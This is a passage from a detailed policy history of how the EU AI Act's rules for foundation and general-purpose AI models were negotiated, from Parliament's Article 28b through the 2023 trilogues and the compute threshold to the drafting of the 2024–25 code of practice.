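**Documentation and registration.** The provider had to give companies building on the model technical documentation and usable instructions, which FLI and the French presidency had both wanted in 2022. It also had to keep the documentation for ten years, run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database. FLI had also requested registration. The registration form in the April draft required the data sources, the computing power and training time, the test results, and an explanation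 of every risk left unmitigated. OpenAI had just declined to publish most of this information for GPT-4.

Providers of models that generate text, images, audio or video also had to make sure people knew they were dealing with AI, train the models with safeguards against illegal content, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the copyrighted material in the training data. The summary requirement addressed a concern of authors and other creators more than a concern of the safety groups.

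FLI welcomed the committees' text in its newsletter, where *Progress on the EU AI Act!* (Jones, 2023) described it as in line with the institute's 2021 position paper and later recommendations. That description is fair as a statement about overlap, but it doesn't establish that FLI caused any particular clause, and several other groups could have made much the same claim.

### Stanford's test of ten providers

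The day after the plenary vote, four researchers at Stanford University published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether companies already met the new duties. They extracted 22 requirements from Parliament's text and kept the 12 they could judge from public information: three on data, two on computing resources, four on the model itself and three on its deployment.

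They wrote a scale from 0 to 4 for each of the 12 requirements, so a perfect score was 48. The two lead authors graded ten providers separately, and all four authors then settled the differences by discussion. The separate grades agreed fairly well. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.74.

No provider came close to full marks. Tech Brew (2023) listed some of the totals: 36 for BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face and the BigScience project; 27 for Google's PaLM 2; 25 for GPT-4; and 21 for Meta's LLaMA. Anthropic, AI21 Labs and the German company Aleph Alpha each scored below 12. Most providers did badly on copyright, energy use, risk mitigation and evaluation. Developers of open models disclosed more about data and computing, while developers of closed models did better on deployment, where PaLM 2 got 11 points out of 12.

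The researchers then added up the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement, which gave 42. For nearly every duty, at least one of the two was already doing most of what the researchers thought the law required. When someone claimed the article was impossible to comply with, a negotiator could now ask which duty they meant and often name a company that already met it.

The argument has a gap, since no single provider scored 42. Some of OpenAI's points came from controlling access to its model, which a developer that publishes its weights can't do. A company that keeps its weights private would have less trouble matching open developers, because it can describe its training data without releasing the model.

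A more serious limitation, given in a footnote, is that the 12 requirements left out some of the most substantive ones, which outsiders could not check. The scores therefore understate how hard it would have been to comply with the whole article. The study is good evidence that companies could disclose more, but it provides almost no evidence about whether anyone could demonstrate an appropriate level of corrigibility.

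The test came too late for Parliament's vote, but the trilogues were only starting. The Stanford group later wrote in *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues) that it had worked extensively with EU legislators in the following months. Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023) led with the low scores, which a company could cite as proof that the rules were unrealistic and a campaigner as proof that they were needed.

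### Were the duties workable?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May that the company would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't. He soon withdrew the threat. The law firm Fieldfisher thought that if the May text were already in force, models such as GPT-3 and PaLM 2 would probably have to leave the market at once. Fieldfisher read the text fairly, but its scenario was a poor forecast because companies would have had a long transition period before the law applied.

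In an open letter, 150 European companies warned of disproportionate costs and a productivity gap with the United States. Cédric O, a former French minister who advised the new AI company Mistral, helped initiate the letter and wrote that the rules would in effect prohibit European language models. Article 28b placed the same duties on a start-up as on Google, and the paperwork would have burdened a small company more. The Stanford group had itself suggested that lawmakers consider reserving additional disclosure duties for the most influential providers.

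Microsoft called the copyright summary "disproportionate and burdensome", and Google found it "unnecessary and difficult to implement". Providing one would have been awkward for companies facing copyright lawsuits, but not impossible. Microsoft also wanted all mention of independent experts removed, although Parliament had already made them optional. The companies had a better case against the interpretability and corrigibility duties, because a provider could not have known in advance what would satisfy a regulator.

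FLI replied with *AI Act Trilogue*, a paper for the trilogues. Brakel and Uuk (2023) argued that investment, computing power and talent, not regulation, would decide Europe's place in AI, and that the builders of general-purpose systems had the money and knowledge to comply. They pointed to commercial aviation, where the risk of dying fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008 while traffic grew by 5% a year. The comparison shows that an industry can grow under heavy regulation, but aviation regulators, unlike those overseeing general-purpose AI, already knew how to test the product.

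### Definitions, late requests and proposals that didn't fit

Parliament's definition of a foundation model drew complaints from both directions. It covered an AI model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* objected that it would cover narrow models, such as weather forecasting models. That seems unlikely, since a weather model isn't designed for general output, though a company might not want to rely on a court agreeing.

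Brakel and Uuk thought the definition too narrow, because a future system might learn in a simulated environment instead of from a huge dataset. This was a good objection, and the final Act mentions large amounts of data only as one way of training a general-purpose model. They also classified Anthropic's Claude as falling outside the definition because Anthropic offered it only as a stand-alone product, and warned that companies would choose their business model to avoid the rules. This complaint was weaker, because Parliament's definition concerned how a developer trains and designs a model, and Article 28b expressly covered stand-alone models.

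In the same paper, FLI asked for "know your customer" checks, which would require a provider to find out how its business customers intended to use a model and check later that they were using it that way. FLI supplied a numbered paragraph ready to insert into Article 28b. The April draft had contained a stricter version, with random checks, copies of identity documents and a signed promise to obey EU law, but the adopted article included none of it. The time to defend the clause had been April and early May. By July, FLI was asking negotiators to restore something Parliament had dropped, and Parliament's negotiators had no mandate to insist on it.

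The Future Society's role at this stage is less clear. Corporate Europe Observatory cites a Future Society report, but that report deals with the most capable models and relates mainly to the tiered scheme that replaced Article 28b in the trilogues.

The AI Act regulates products that companies put on the EU market, so it had no place for requests such as a six-month halt to training in American laboratories, however early they arrived. Parliament could have labelled foundation models high-risk, but the requirements for that label were written for systems with a known purpose. Article 28b avoided both problems by giving foundation models their own list of duties. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, still counted unpredictability and self-reporting among the weak points of Parliament's approach. Without a mandatory outside check, the company that trained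 a model would also have decided whether its tests were good enough.

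## Keeping binding rules in the final negotiations, late 2023

Parliament and the Council began the trilogues in June 2023 with different texts on general-purpose AI. Parliament's Article 28b put the same duties on every foundation model, while the Council had left the duties to an implementing act that the Commission might write later. Spain, which took over the Council presidency in July, had until the end of the year to find a compromise. European elections were due the following June, so a failed negotiation could have delayed the whole Act or even prevented its adoption.

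Groups that wanted binding rules for model developers first had to deal with the fair complaint that Article 28b treated start-ups the same as Google. They faced a much bigger problem in November, when France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the rules with a code of conduct.

### The Future Society's blueprint

The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), published on 27 September, dealt with the complaint about start-ups by scaling the duties to the model. It proposed three tiers:

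- **Generative AI systems**, meaning finished products built on a model, would have the fewest duties. The Future Society counted more than 400 providers.
- **Type-I GPAI models** would have more duties. It counted about 14 providers.
- **Type-II GPAI models**, the cutting-edge ones, would have to meet the full list. It counted about 10 providers.

Six companies appear in both model tiers, so the counts imply about 18 separate companies that train general-purpose models.

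The Future Society complained that most definitions lumped models together with the products built on them, and argued that proportionality required separating the two. A firm that sells a marketing tool built on GPT-4 provides a generative AI system, but it didn't train GPT-4 and can't retrain it. If the law put models and products in one category, it would either give 400 firms duties that only 18 could carry out or limit those 18 to duties light enough for all 400.

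The Future Society separated the two tiers of models by how general their capabilities were, which it thought predicted risk quite well. There was no agreed way to measure generality, so it suggested training compute as a stand-in. Developers know how much compute they use and can predict it before training starts, because it is one of their largest costs. The Future Society presented compute as an approximation that regulators should keep updating until they had something better.

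The blueprint also covered open-source models, combinations of models and enforcement. Its count of ten providers was probably the most useful part politically, because negotiators could now say that the strictest rules would apply to about ten companies, most of them large and American. Corporate Europe Observatory repeated the figure and named Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon among the ten.

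The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had taken a different position in July. In their trilogue paper, Brakel and Uuk wanted one class covering all general-purpose AI, with an outside body assessing every provider, as the bill envisaged for real-time remote biometric identification. They also wanted a new EU agency to coordinate enforcement, and automatic logs so that customers could report failures to the developer. They objected that if there were separate classes, companies would change their business model to escape the stricter one. That objection doesn't apply to a compute threshold, since changing sales contracts doesn't alter how much compute a company used to train its model. FLI's single class would also have subjected a small European developer to the same assessment as OpenAI.

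Smaller safety groups also wrote for the trilogues. *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023), written for the science-policy organization Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, made six recommendations. Its first page contained paragraphs ready to insert into the law.

### The Spanish compromise

Euractiv reported that the Spanish presidency circulated a paper on 17 October with possible "landing zones" for the next trilogue. European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement by critics of the paper, contains one of the more detailed public descriptions of it. The German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies, Lengoo and Nyonic, joined the statement.

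Spain also proposed three tiers of requirements. Every foundation model would need documentation, benchmark results and internal red-teaming, in which a company's own staff try to make the model misbehave. Vetted outsiders would also red-team "very capable" foundation models, identified by compute. The third tier covered general-purpose systems with a very large number of business or private users.

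Spain's scheme resembles The Future Society's in separating models from systems and in using compute, although the similarity isn't enough to show who deserves credit. Unlike The Future Society, which gave finished products the lightest duties, Spain singled out the most popular ones for extra rules.

The trilogue on 24 October went fairly well. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*, Parliament gave up its plan for uniform rules and accepted that the stricter duties would apply only to the most powerful models. The presidency presented draft duties on 5 November. Two days later it proposed giving the Commission exclusive power to investigate and enforce some of these duties, including by demanding access to a model, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

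### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google responded to the tiered approach in October with *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, a paper that Corporate Europe Observatory later published. Google mainly objected to the compute threshold. It argued that compute tracks capability only while the model's architecture, training algorithm and data stay the same, and pointed to small models such as Mistral 7B that performed surprisingly well. It also argued that two models with equal compute would not be equally safe if only one had been carefully tested.

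The argument about small models is good. The comparison of the two models is weaker, because a threshold only determines which companies have to test, and the careful company in Google's example would already be doing most of what the law required.

Google preferred performance benchmarks, which it compared to crash tests for cars. But it admitted in the same paper that such benchmarks were "not commonly established or defined", and it wanted voluntary codes to define them. Until the codes did so, it would have been unclear which models the stricter rules covered.

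Google also opposed mandatory external testing. It said there might be too few qualified testers, and that a tester working for several companies would see the secrets of each. Both were reasonable worries in 2023. Google proposed instead that providers disclose how they did their red-teaming but not what they found. Officials would then know that a company had tested a model, but not whether the model had failed.

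Corporate Europe Observatory writes that Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models. In the October paper, Google asked them to reject only the tier for widely used systems. For advanced models, it proposed a code of practice that the Commission would set up with industry and AI experts.

Microsoft told member states on 13 October that the law should cover foundation models by "focusing only on the most capable category". The Observatory takes this as proof that Microsoft had inside knowledge, since the press didn't report the Spanish tiers until 17 October. That may be right, but the wording alone doesn't prove it, because The Future Society had published its tiers in September and Google had written about "the most capable foundation models" early that month.

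Meta sent governments a 134-page table laid out like the negotiators' own. It replaced the official column for the draft agreement with one titled "Meta's suggestion" and gave reasons for each change. FLI had used the same method in 2022 when it supplied finished articles, but no policy research organization could match this volume.

Companies also had far more access to senior officials than civil society did. The Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, up to the autumn. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations and 12 were with civil society.

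### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Unlike American companies, which could offer arguments and money, Mistral and Aleph Alpha could offer the French and German governments a European competitor. Mistral was founded in May 2023, raised €105 million within four weeks and had about eighteen staff. Bram Vranken, a campaigner at Corporate Europe Observatory, wrote in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* that the company opened a Brussels lobbying office that summer. Cédric O, a former French minister who advised Mistral, ran its EU relations. Vranken describes him as someone President Macron listens to, and says he played a key role in turning the French government against the rules.

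Aleph Alpha had recently raised $500 million. Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, met French and Italian officials and technology companies in October and said afterwards, "We need an innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI."

On 5 December, Verfassungsblog (2023) attributed the three governments' position to pressure from the two companies. The companies certainly lobbied, but the governments also wanted them to succeed. It is less clear how much persuasion a government needed to protect a company it already saw as a national champion.

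Aleph Alpha's public position was also milder than what the governments later proposed. The statement it signed with the European AI Forum on 24 October rejected the compute threshold but accepted documentation duties for every foundation model. Developers who published their model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. All others would face outside red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards, which was stricter than anything in the final Act. However, the proposal had a large loophole, because a developer could withhold material to protect intellectual property or business secrets and apparently still count as open.

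### The three-country paper

By mid-November, France, Germany and other member states had publicly opposed the Spanish tiers, and Parliament's negotiators had walked out of a meeting over the issue. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that Parliament's co-rapporteur Brando Benifei said on 15 November that leaving foundation models out of the text and handing them to a later body might unblock the talks, but that "delegating is not the desired scenario".

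On 18 November, Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a non-paper, or informal document with no official status. They called it "mandatory self-regulation". The mandatory part was a model card, which every developer would have to publish. It would describe what the model can do and where it fails, with details such as its number of parameters and the results of bias studies and red-teaming.

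An AI governance body could check the cards, and companies could report developers that broke the code of conduct. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules during an observation period and didn't correct the problem, officials could study the failures, assess the impact of possible remedies and then set up a system of sanctions. The paper didn't say how long the observation period would last.

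Italy, France and Germany suggested separating models from general-purpose systems, as The Future Society had. But they drew the opposite conclusion, that the law should regulate the systems, because the risk lay in how people applied AI. They explicitly opposed a two-tier approach for models.

The three countries have nearly half of the EU's population. Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four states with more than 35% of the population, so the three needed only one more. The paper was expected to speed up the negotiations, according to a news agency report published by Euronews, *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on the future of AI regulation* (2023). On 27 November, another technical meeting ended with no progress on foundation models, Agence Europe reported in *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

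The Commission had already suggested a compromise on 19 November that kept the tiers and added codes of practice for models with systemic risk. The governments would get a code, but it would be subordinate to legal duties instead of replacing them.

### The letters of late November

Supporters of binding rules now had to choose between defending Parliament's original text and backing the weaker Spanish compromise, and many backed the compromise. In a joint letter with researchers and other organizations, the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, called the Spanish proposal "a balanced approach" (Open Markets Institute, *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach*, 2023). Backing the compromise was sensible, because by then the realistic alternative to its tiers was a code of conduct.

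On 26 November experts appealed directly to Macron, Meloni and Scholz in the AI4People Institute's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023). AlgorithmWatch, a rights group, warned that the breakdown in negotiations put protection against all kinds of AI at risk, including systems unrelated to chatbots. Rights groups had spent years working on those other parts of the Act and could have lost them because of the dispute over foundation models.

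The Centre for Future Generations argued in *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* that the three governments would leave the companies building the most powerful AI the least regulated. It compared checking only applications to inspecting a building's rooms while ignoring its design. It also cited OpenAI, whose chief executive had just been removed and reinstated within days, as a reason not to rely on a company's internal governance. In a mistake that mattered in this debate, the article describes Article 28b as having tiers, which actually came from the Spanish presidency.

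In a joint statement, DigitalEurope (2023) said that the concept of a "high-impact" model "cannot be measured and is not future proof". But the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, supported duties for model developers.

Stanford CRFM, the research center whose staff had graded ten providers in June, published its own compromise on 1 December. It estimated the technical cost of each disclosure it proposed for ordinary models, and rated only three as more than minimal: data sources, the summary of the data, and risks with their mitigations. The estimates excluded legal costs, which might well be the larger expense for a small company. For the stricter tier, the center wanted to measure a model's impact by factors such as its customers, users and downstream applications. That would identify the models society depends on, but mostly after their release, whereas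 a regulator can use compute to classify a model before anyone has used it.

### The agreement of 8 December

The last trilogue opened on 6 December and ended in a deal two days later. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, negotiators had considered compute thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 operations before settling on 10^25. They also let providers contest the classification, an idea taken from the EU's rules for very large digital platforms.

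| Proposal | What it asked for | What the Act contains |
|---|---|---|
| Brakel and Uuk (FLI), July | One class of general-purpose AI, outside assessment, rules in the law itself | Two classes, no compulsory outside assessment, brief duties in the law and detail in a code |
| The Future Society, September | Three tiers, with compute standing in for generality | Two tiers of models, with compute creating a presumption; separate transparency rules for some AI systems |
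| Google, October | No compute threshold, no tier for widely used systems, a code for advanced models | A compute threshold, no tier for widely used systems, a code backed by binding duties |
| Spanish presidency, October | Extra duties for very capable models and for widely used systems | Extra duties for very capable models; user numbers help the Commission designate a model |
| European AI Forum, October | Few duties for open models, outside tests and audits for closed ones | Lighter documentation for open models unless they have systemic risk; no compulsory outside tests |
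| Italy, France and Germany, November | Model cards and a code of conduct, no tiers, no sanctions at first | Documentation, a code, two tiers and fines |
| Stanford CRFM, December | Two tiers based on impact, with the AI Office setting the line | Two tiers, with a line in the law that the Commission can change |

Some governments remained unhappy. *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (Genna, 2024) describes talk of reopening the trilogue, which a blocking minority could have forced. The member states' ambassadors still approved the text on 2 February 2024, and Parliament approved it on 13 March.

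### What 10^25 operations means

The threshold is based on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European AI Forum mistakenly described it in operations per second, which measures a computer's speed. A slower computer can reach the same total by running for longer.

Training a typical language model takes a total number of operations roughly equal to 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations to make the model's prediction and about four to work out how to correct it.

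A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

This is 63% of the threshold. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, the total is 3.6 × 10^25, more than three times the threshold. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

Negotiators considered a very wide range of thresholds. A threshold of 10^21 would have covered a model with one billion parameters trained on 170 billion tokens, small enough for a university group to train. At 10^26, even the 400-billion-parameter model would have fallen below the threshold. The chosen threshold also left Mistral 7B far outside the stricter tier. If Mistral had trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the training would have used about a sixteenth of the threshold amount of compute. Mistral was presumably more worried about the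 larger models it hoped to build.

Under the formula, training on more data raises a model's compute, which partly answers the common objection that small models trained on more data can beat larger ones. The 70-billion-parameter model would cross the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens. The formula doesn't capture better data, better algorithms or distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. As these improve, a model below the threshold can do what once took far more compute, which is why the Commission can designate such models and amend the threshold.

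The legal definition behind the compute threshold is less satisfactory than the threshold itself, which at least gives a company a number to check first. A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Genna calls the definition of systemic risk somewhat tautological and thinks the Commission has enough discretion to conduct "a real industrial policy".

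### What the negotiators conceded

Negotiators kept Parliament's Article 28b duty to identify and reduce risks only for models with systemic risk. They also dropped the compulsory outside red-teaming in the Spanish paper.

For models below the threshold, the result is fairly close to what the three governments wanted. A provider has to document the model and share information, much as it would have with a model card, but it also has copyright duties and the Commission can fine it.

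For models above the threshold, the main concession was moving the detail of the duties into a code.

Supporters of the deal can reasonably say that this saved the duties. The three governments had proposed a code without a law, and the deal gave them a code that helps companies comply with one. A code is also easier to revise than a law. If lawmakers had written specific tests into the Act in December 2023, providers might now be running tests designed for GPT-4.

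The less favourable reading is that the negotiators agreed on the easy part and postponed the rest. Brakel and Uuk had warned in July that leaving rules for general-purpose AI to implementing acts would delay those rules, and a code carries a similar risk. A code also has less democratic backing than a law, since Parliament doesn't vote on it. Gstrein and colleagues list democratic legitimacy among the open questions about the Act's approach, along with whether authorities can enforce it. Companies that had failed to remove the duties could still try to weaken them in the code.

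Both readings are partly right, but the first is more convincing about the choice negotiators faced. Without the concession, France, Germany and Italy might have found a fourth country to help them block the text. A weak code can be rewritten under an existing law, but a voluntary scheme would have needed a new law before anyone could enforce it.

EU law also limits how much a code can decide. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's vice-president for technology while experts were still drafting the code, cites a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice that essential rules "must be laid down in the basic legislation and may not be delegated". On that principle, the code's drafters could work out how a provider should test for a systemic risk but couldn't excuse the provider from a duty that the Act imposes.

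## Gaining access to the drafting of the code

The December 2023 agreement left the detail of the GPAI rules to a code of practice, but Article 56 contains very little on how to write one, and no other EU law sets out a procedure. A 2012 regulation governs technical standards, whereas the Commission can organize the drafting of a code largely as it likes, as Torchio and Goodger (2025) point out in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre. An organization that wanted to shape the text therefore had to find out what procedure the Commission planned, and then gain as much access to the drafters as that procedure allowed.

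### The call of July 2024

The AI Office announced the procedure on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited companies, non-profits, academics and other experts to join a plenary, an assembly that would meet online and divide into four working groups:

- Working Group 1 covered transparency and copyright.
- Working Group 2 covered the identification and assessment of systemic risks, starting from a list of risks that the AI Office would propose.
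- Working Group 3 covered technical measures to reduce those risks, including cybersecurity.
- Working Group 4 covered risk management and governance inside the companies.

Participants could join as many groups as they wanted. Applications closed on 25 August, so organizations had less than four weeks to apply, during the summer holidays. Anyone who missed the deadline couldn't attend the opening plenary.

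The entry requirements depended on the type of applicant. A provider had to show that it offered a model in the EU or had taken genuine steps towards doing so. A civil society organization had to be present in the EU, show a legitimate interest in the code and represent a group of people affected by it. Academics, independent experts and "related organisations with relevant expertise" only had to show expertise in one of the working groups' subjects, and could be based anywhere. This last category suited policy research organizations, which publish research but mostly have no members to represent. A small rights group without members could have found it harder to qualify. The call's advice to such organizations was to work through a more representative one.

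The AI Office also opened a public consultation and promised to base the first draft on the responses. It received almost 430 submissions, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). As with the Act, the best time to submit a proposal was probably before the first draft was written.

### The thirteen chairs

The chairs and vice-chairs had by far the most influence of anyone outside the Commission, because they wrote the drafts. The AI Office chose them from academics and independent experts who had volunteered. They had to know the subject, be able to manage a large discussion, and have no financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality.

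The position was unpaid but required weekly work from September 2024 to at least April 2025, with some intensive periods. In practice, this favoured people whose university or non-profit would keep paying them while they did the work.

The Commission announced its choices on 30 September, in a notice that IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduced with short biographies.

| Group | Name and role | Institution or background |
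|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuria Oliver, co-chair for transparency | ELLIS Alicante Foundation |
| 1 | Alexander Peukert, co-chair for copyright | Goethe University Frankfurt |
| 1 | Rishi Bommasani, vice-chair | Stanford University |
| 1 | Céline Castets-Renard, vice-chair | University of Ottawa |
| 2 | Matthias Samwald, chair | Medical University of Vienna |
| 2 | Marta Ziosi, vice-chair | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
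| 2 | Alexander Zacherl, vice-chair | Independent; earlier at the UK AI Safety Institute and DeepMind |
| 3 | Yoshua Bengio, chair | Université de Montréal and Mila |
| 3 | Daniel Privitera, vice-chair | KIRA Center, Berlin |
| 3 | Nitarshan Rajkumar, vice-chair | University of Cambridge; co-founder of the UK AI Safety Institute |
| 4 | Marietje Schaake, chair | Stanford University; former member of the European Parliament |
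| 4 | Markus Anderljung, vice-chair | Center for a New American Security; earlier deputy director of the Centre for the Governance of AI |
| 4 | Anka Reuel, vice-chair | Stanford University |

Two of the thirteen came from independent policy research groups. Privitera founded and runs the KIRA Center, an AI policy non-profit. Anderljung had helped to lead the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. Ziosi's university institute does similar work. Going by their biographies, none of the thirteen worked for any of the six organizations that had followed the Act through its earlier stages.

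Even so, people worried about the most capable models had good reason to be pleased with the appointments. Bengio had signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter in 2023, and Privitera was lead writer of an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Zacherl and Rajkumar had helped to set up the British government's institute for testing such models. The nine chairs and vice-chairs of Groups 2 to 4 wrote what became the Safety and Security chapter. Few people knew how to test a model for dangerous capabilities in 2024, and many of them belonged to the same circle of researchers, so choosing people for their expertise was likely to produce a list like this.

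*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, complained that the working groups were "led by members of civil society". The description is odd because most of the leaders were university researchers. None of their biographies lists a job at a rights group, so the organizations that had worked on discrimination and surveillance since 2021 had no one of their own among the drafters.

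### How a drafting round worked

The call set out three rounds of comments. In each, the chairs would issue a draft, the working groups would discuss it online, and participants would have two weeks to comment in writing. The chairs would then use this feedback to write the next draft. The call did not provide for a vote, so a participant had to convince the chairs, and the number of others who agreed made little formal difference.

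The first draft came out on 14 November 2024. The chairs' opening statement in *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* set a deadline for responses of noon on 28 November, two weeks later. CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* reported that comments on the second draft, published on 19 December, were due by 15 January. That gave participants almost four weeks, but nearly half of that time fell between Christmas Eve and the first days of January.

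The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a March 2025 page on the process, gives the rest of the schedule. After the second draft, the working groups met in the week of 13 January. The following week, the chairs met the providers and, separately, officials from the member states. A plenary on 27 January summed up the round. The same sequence began again with the third draft on 11 March.

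Providers took part in the plenary, but they also had their own workshops with the chairs. The first took place on 23 October, three weeks before the first draft. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the chairs would question the companies, for instance about their consultation answers. The discussion was under Chatham House rules, which let people repeat what they heard without saying who said it. The AI Office promised to write high-level minutes and send them to all plenary participants.

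The member states worked through the AI Board, whose subgroup on general-purpose AI met the chairs during the drafting rounds. Research organizations could therefore also reach the drafters through a national ministry, without a speaking slot. Parliament had no formal role, but it invited the chairs to a meeting on 11 December. The AI Office also admitted public bodies from around the world as observers.

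### What participants could actually do

On 30 April 2025, the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and Germany's LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation of the drafting process. They had interviewed insiders and obtained confidential papers that companies had sent to governments. The report doesn't give the number of interviewees, and several spoke anonymously. Its account of the meetings is still credible, because participants from the freedom of expression group Article 19 and the European Writers' Council described them under their own names.

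Participants had to submit questions beforehand through Slido, an online tool where others could vote for them. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular questions, although sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. During the meeting, nobody could turn on their own microphone or write in a chat, and people reacted to speakers with emojis.

The European Commission described the November meetings differently, saying that participants could give "verbal feedback", question the chairs and answer polls. The two accounts are compatible, because some people did speak but had to apply for a slot in advance. According to the investigation, the deadline for applying could fall before participants had received the document under discussion.

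Non-profits also had trouble finding each other. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of individual participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked people up afterwards to find allies. Because popular questions got answered, groups that couldn't coordinate were at a disadvantage to the large companies, which already knew one another and shared trade associations.

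Sources told the investigators that the other participants never received the promised minutes of the provider workshops. If so, the AI Office broke one of the few commitments in its call that would have made up for closing those workshops to everyone else. Without minutes, a group that had argued for stricter testing couldn't know what objections the companies had raised, so it couldn't answer them.

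Civil society organizations had long asked for a workshop of their own and got one only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 said the organizers told participants at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible. By contrast, the companies had their first workshop before the chairs had written anything.

The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that no one had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Euronews). The second claim contradicts the Commission's own call, which offered providers workshops in addition to their place in the plenary. Article 56 would have been a better defence, because it gives providers a stronger standing in the drafting than anyone else.

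Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain told the investigators that the design "could be seen as a compromise", since the Commission had included civil society without being obliged to and had given providers direct access in return. He was right about the design, because the drafters needed to know what the companies could do, and people who run large models could tell them things nobody else knew. That is a good reason to hold the workshops, but it doesn't explain the missing minutes.

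### Who outnumbered whom

Google also complained about the process, telling the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. CCIA Europe, the technology industry association, had published a similar complaint from the lawyer Yann Padova, who told one of its roundtables that providers made up only 5% of the participants the AI Office had admitted. He thought their expertise should take priority because the rules were for them. The association also interviewed Nicolas Moës, The Future Society's executive director, who made civil society's case for including diverse voices in the drafting.

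The European Partnership for Democracy objected in *Democracy and Electoral Processes* that only 11% of participants represented civil society, while nearly half came from industry.

These percentages are easy to misread because the sources count different things. The Commission's "nearly 1,000" is the number of people who attended the online opening on 30 September. Corporate Europe Observatory's "nearly four hundred" is the number of organizations admitted. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a note for members of the European Parliament, gives a third total, also from the Commission, of nearly 1,400 participants in the first round of drafting. It isn't clear why this is so much higher than the usual 1,000, but some people may have signed up and not come to the opening.

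The 5% almost certainly refers to people. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited to the provider workshops, so a little over 30 companies were invited. Five percent of 400 organizations would be 20, which is too few, while 5% of 1,000 people is 50, which fits if some companies sent more than one person.

If the other percentages have the same base, about 110 people came from civil society and nearly 500 from industry, and both complaints are correct. Civil society had about twice as many people in the plenary as the model providers, and industry as a whole had more than four times as many as civil society. Most industry participants were not model providers, and some would have wanted strict duties for providers, as the European Digital SME Alliance had during the negotiations on the Act.

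Google's complaint about being outnumbered is the weaker one, because participants did not vote and most were muted. A company with a few seats in the plenary and a regular meeting with the chairs was better placed than a hundred participants responding with emojis. Staffing also mattered. According to the investigation, many civil society organizations relied on one or two people to follow the entire process, including four working groups and drafts that arrived at short notice.

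### The closed last phase

Participants sent in their last comments at the end of March 2025. The final text was due in April under the call, but the Commission did not publish it until 10 July. For more than three months the chairs and the AI Office revised the code without showing a new draft to the plenary.

Some companies apparently had privileged access to the draft code. Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (30 June 2025) that a few leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". The article doesn't say which companies saw the text or when, and The Future Society had its own hopes for the code. But other participants gave similar accounts. WITNESS, a human rights organization that works with video, criticized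 a "closed-doors process conducted with industry" in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, and experts from the working groups told Torchio and Goodger that the Commission became much less open around the time of the third draft.

The call had promised providers a chance at the closing plenary to say whether they would use the code, and a code that no large provider signed would have embarrassed the Commission. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that some in the EU had come to measure the code's success by its signatures, which let companies demand changes by threatening not to sign. They urged the Commission to use its leverage, since it could approve the code for the whole EU without those signatures.

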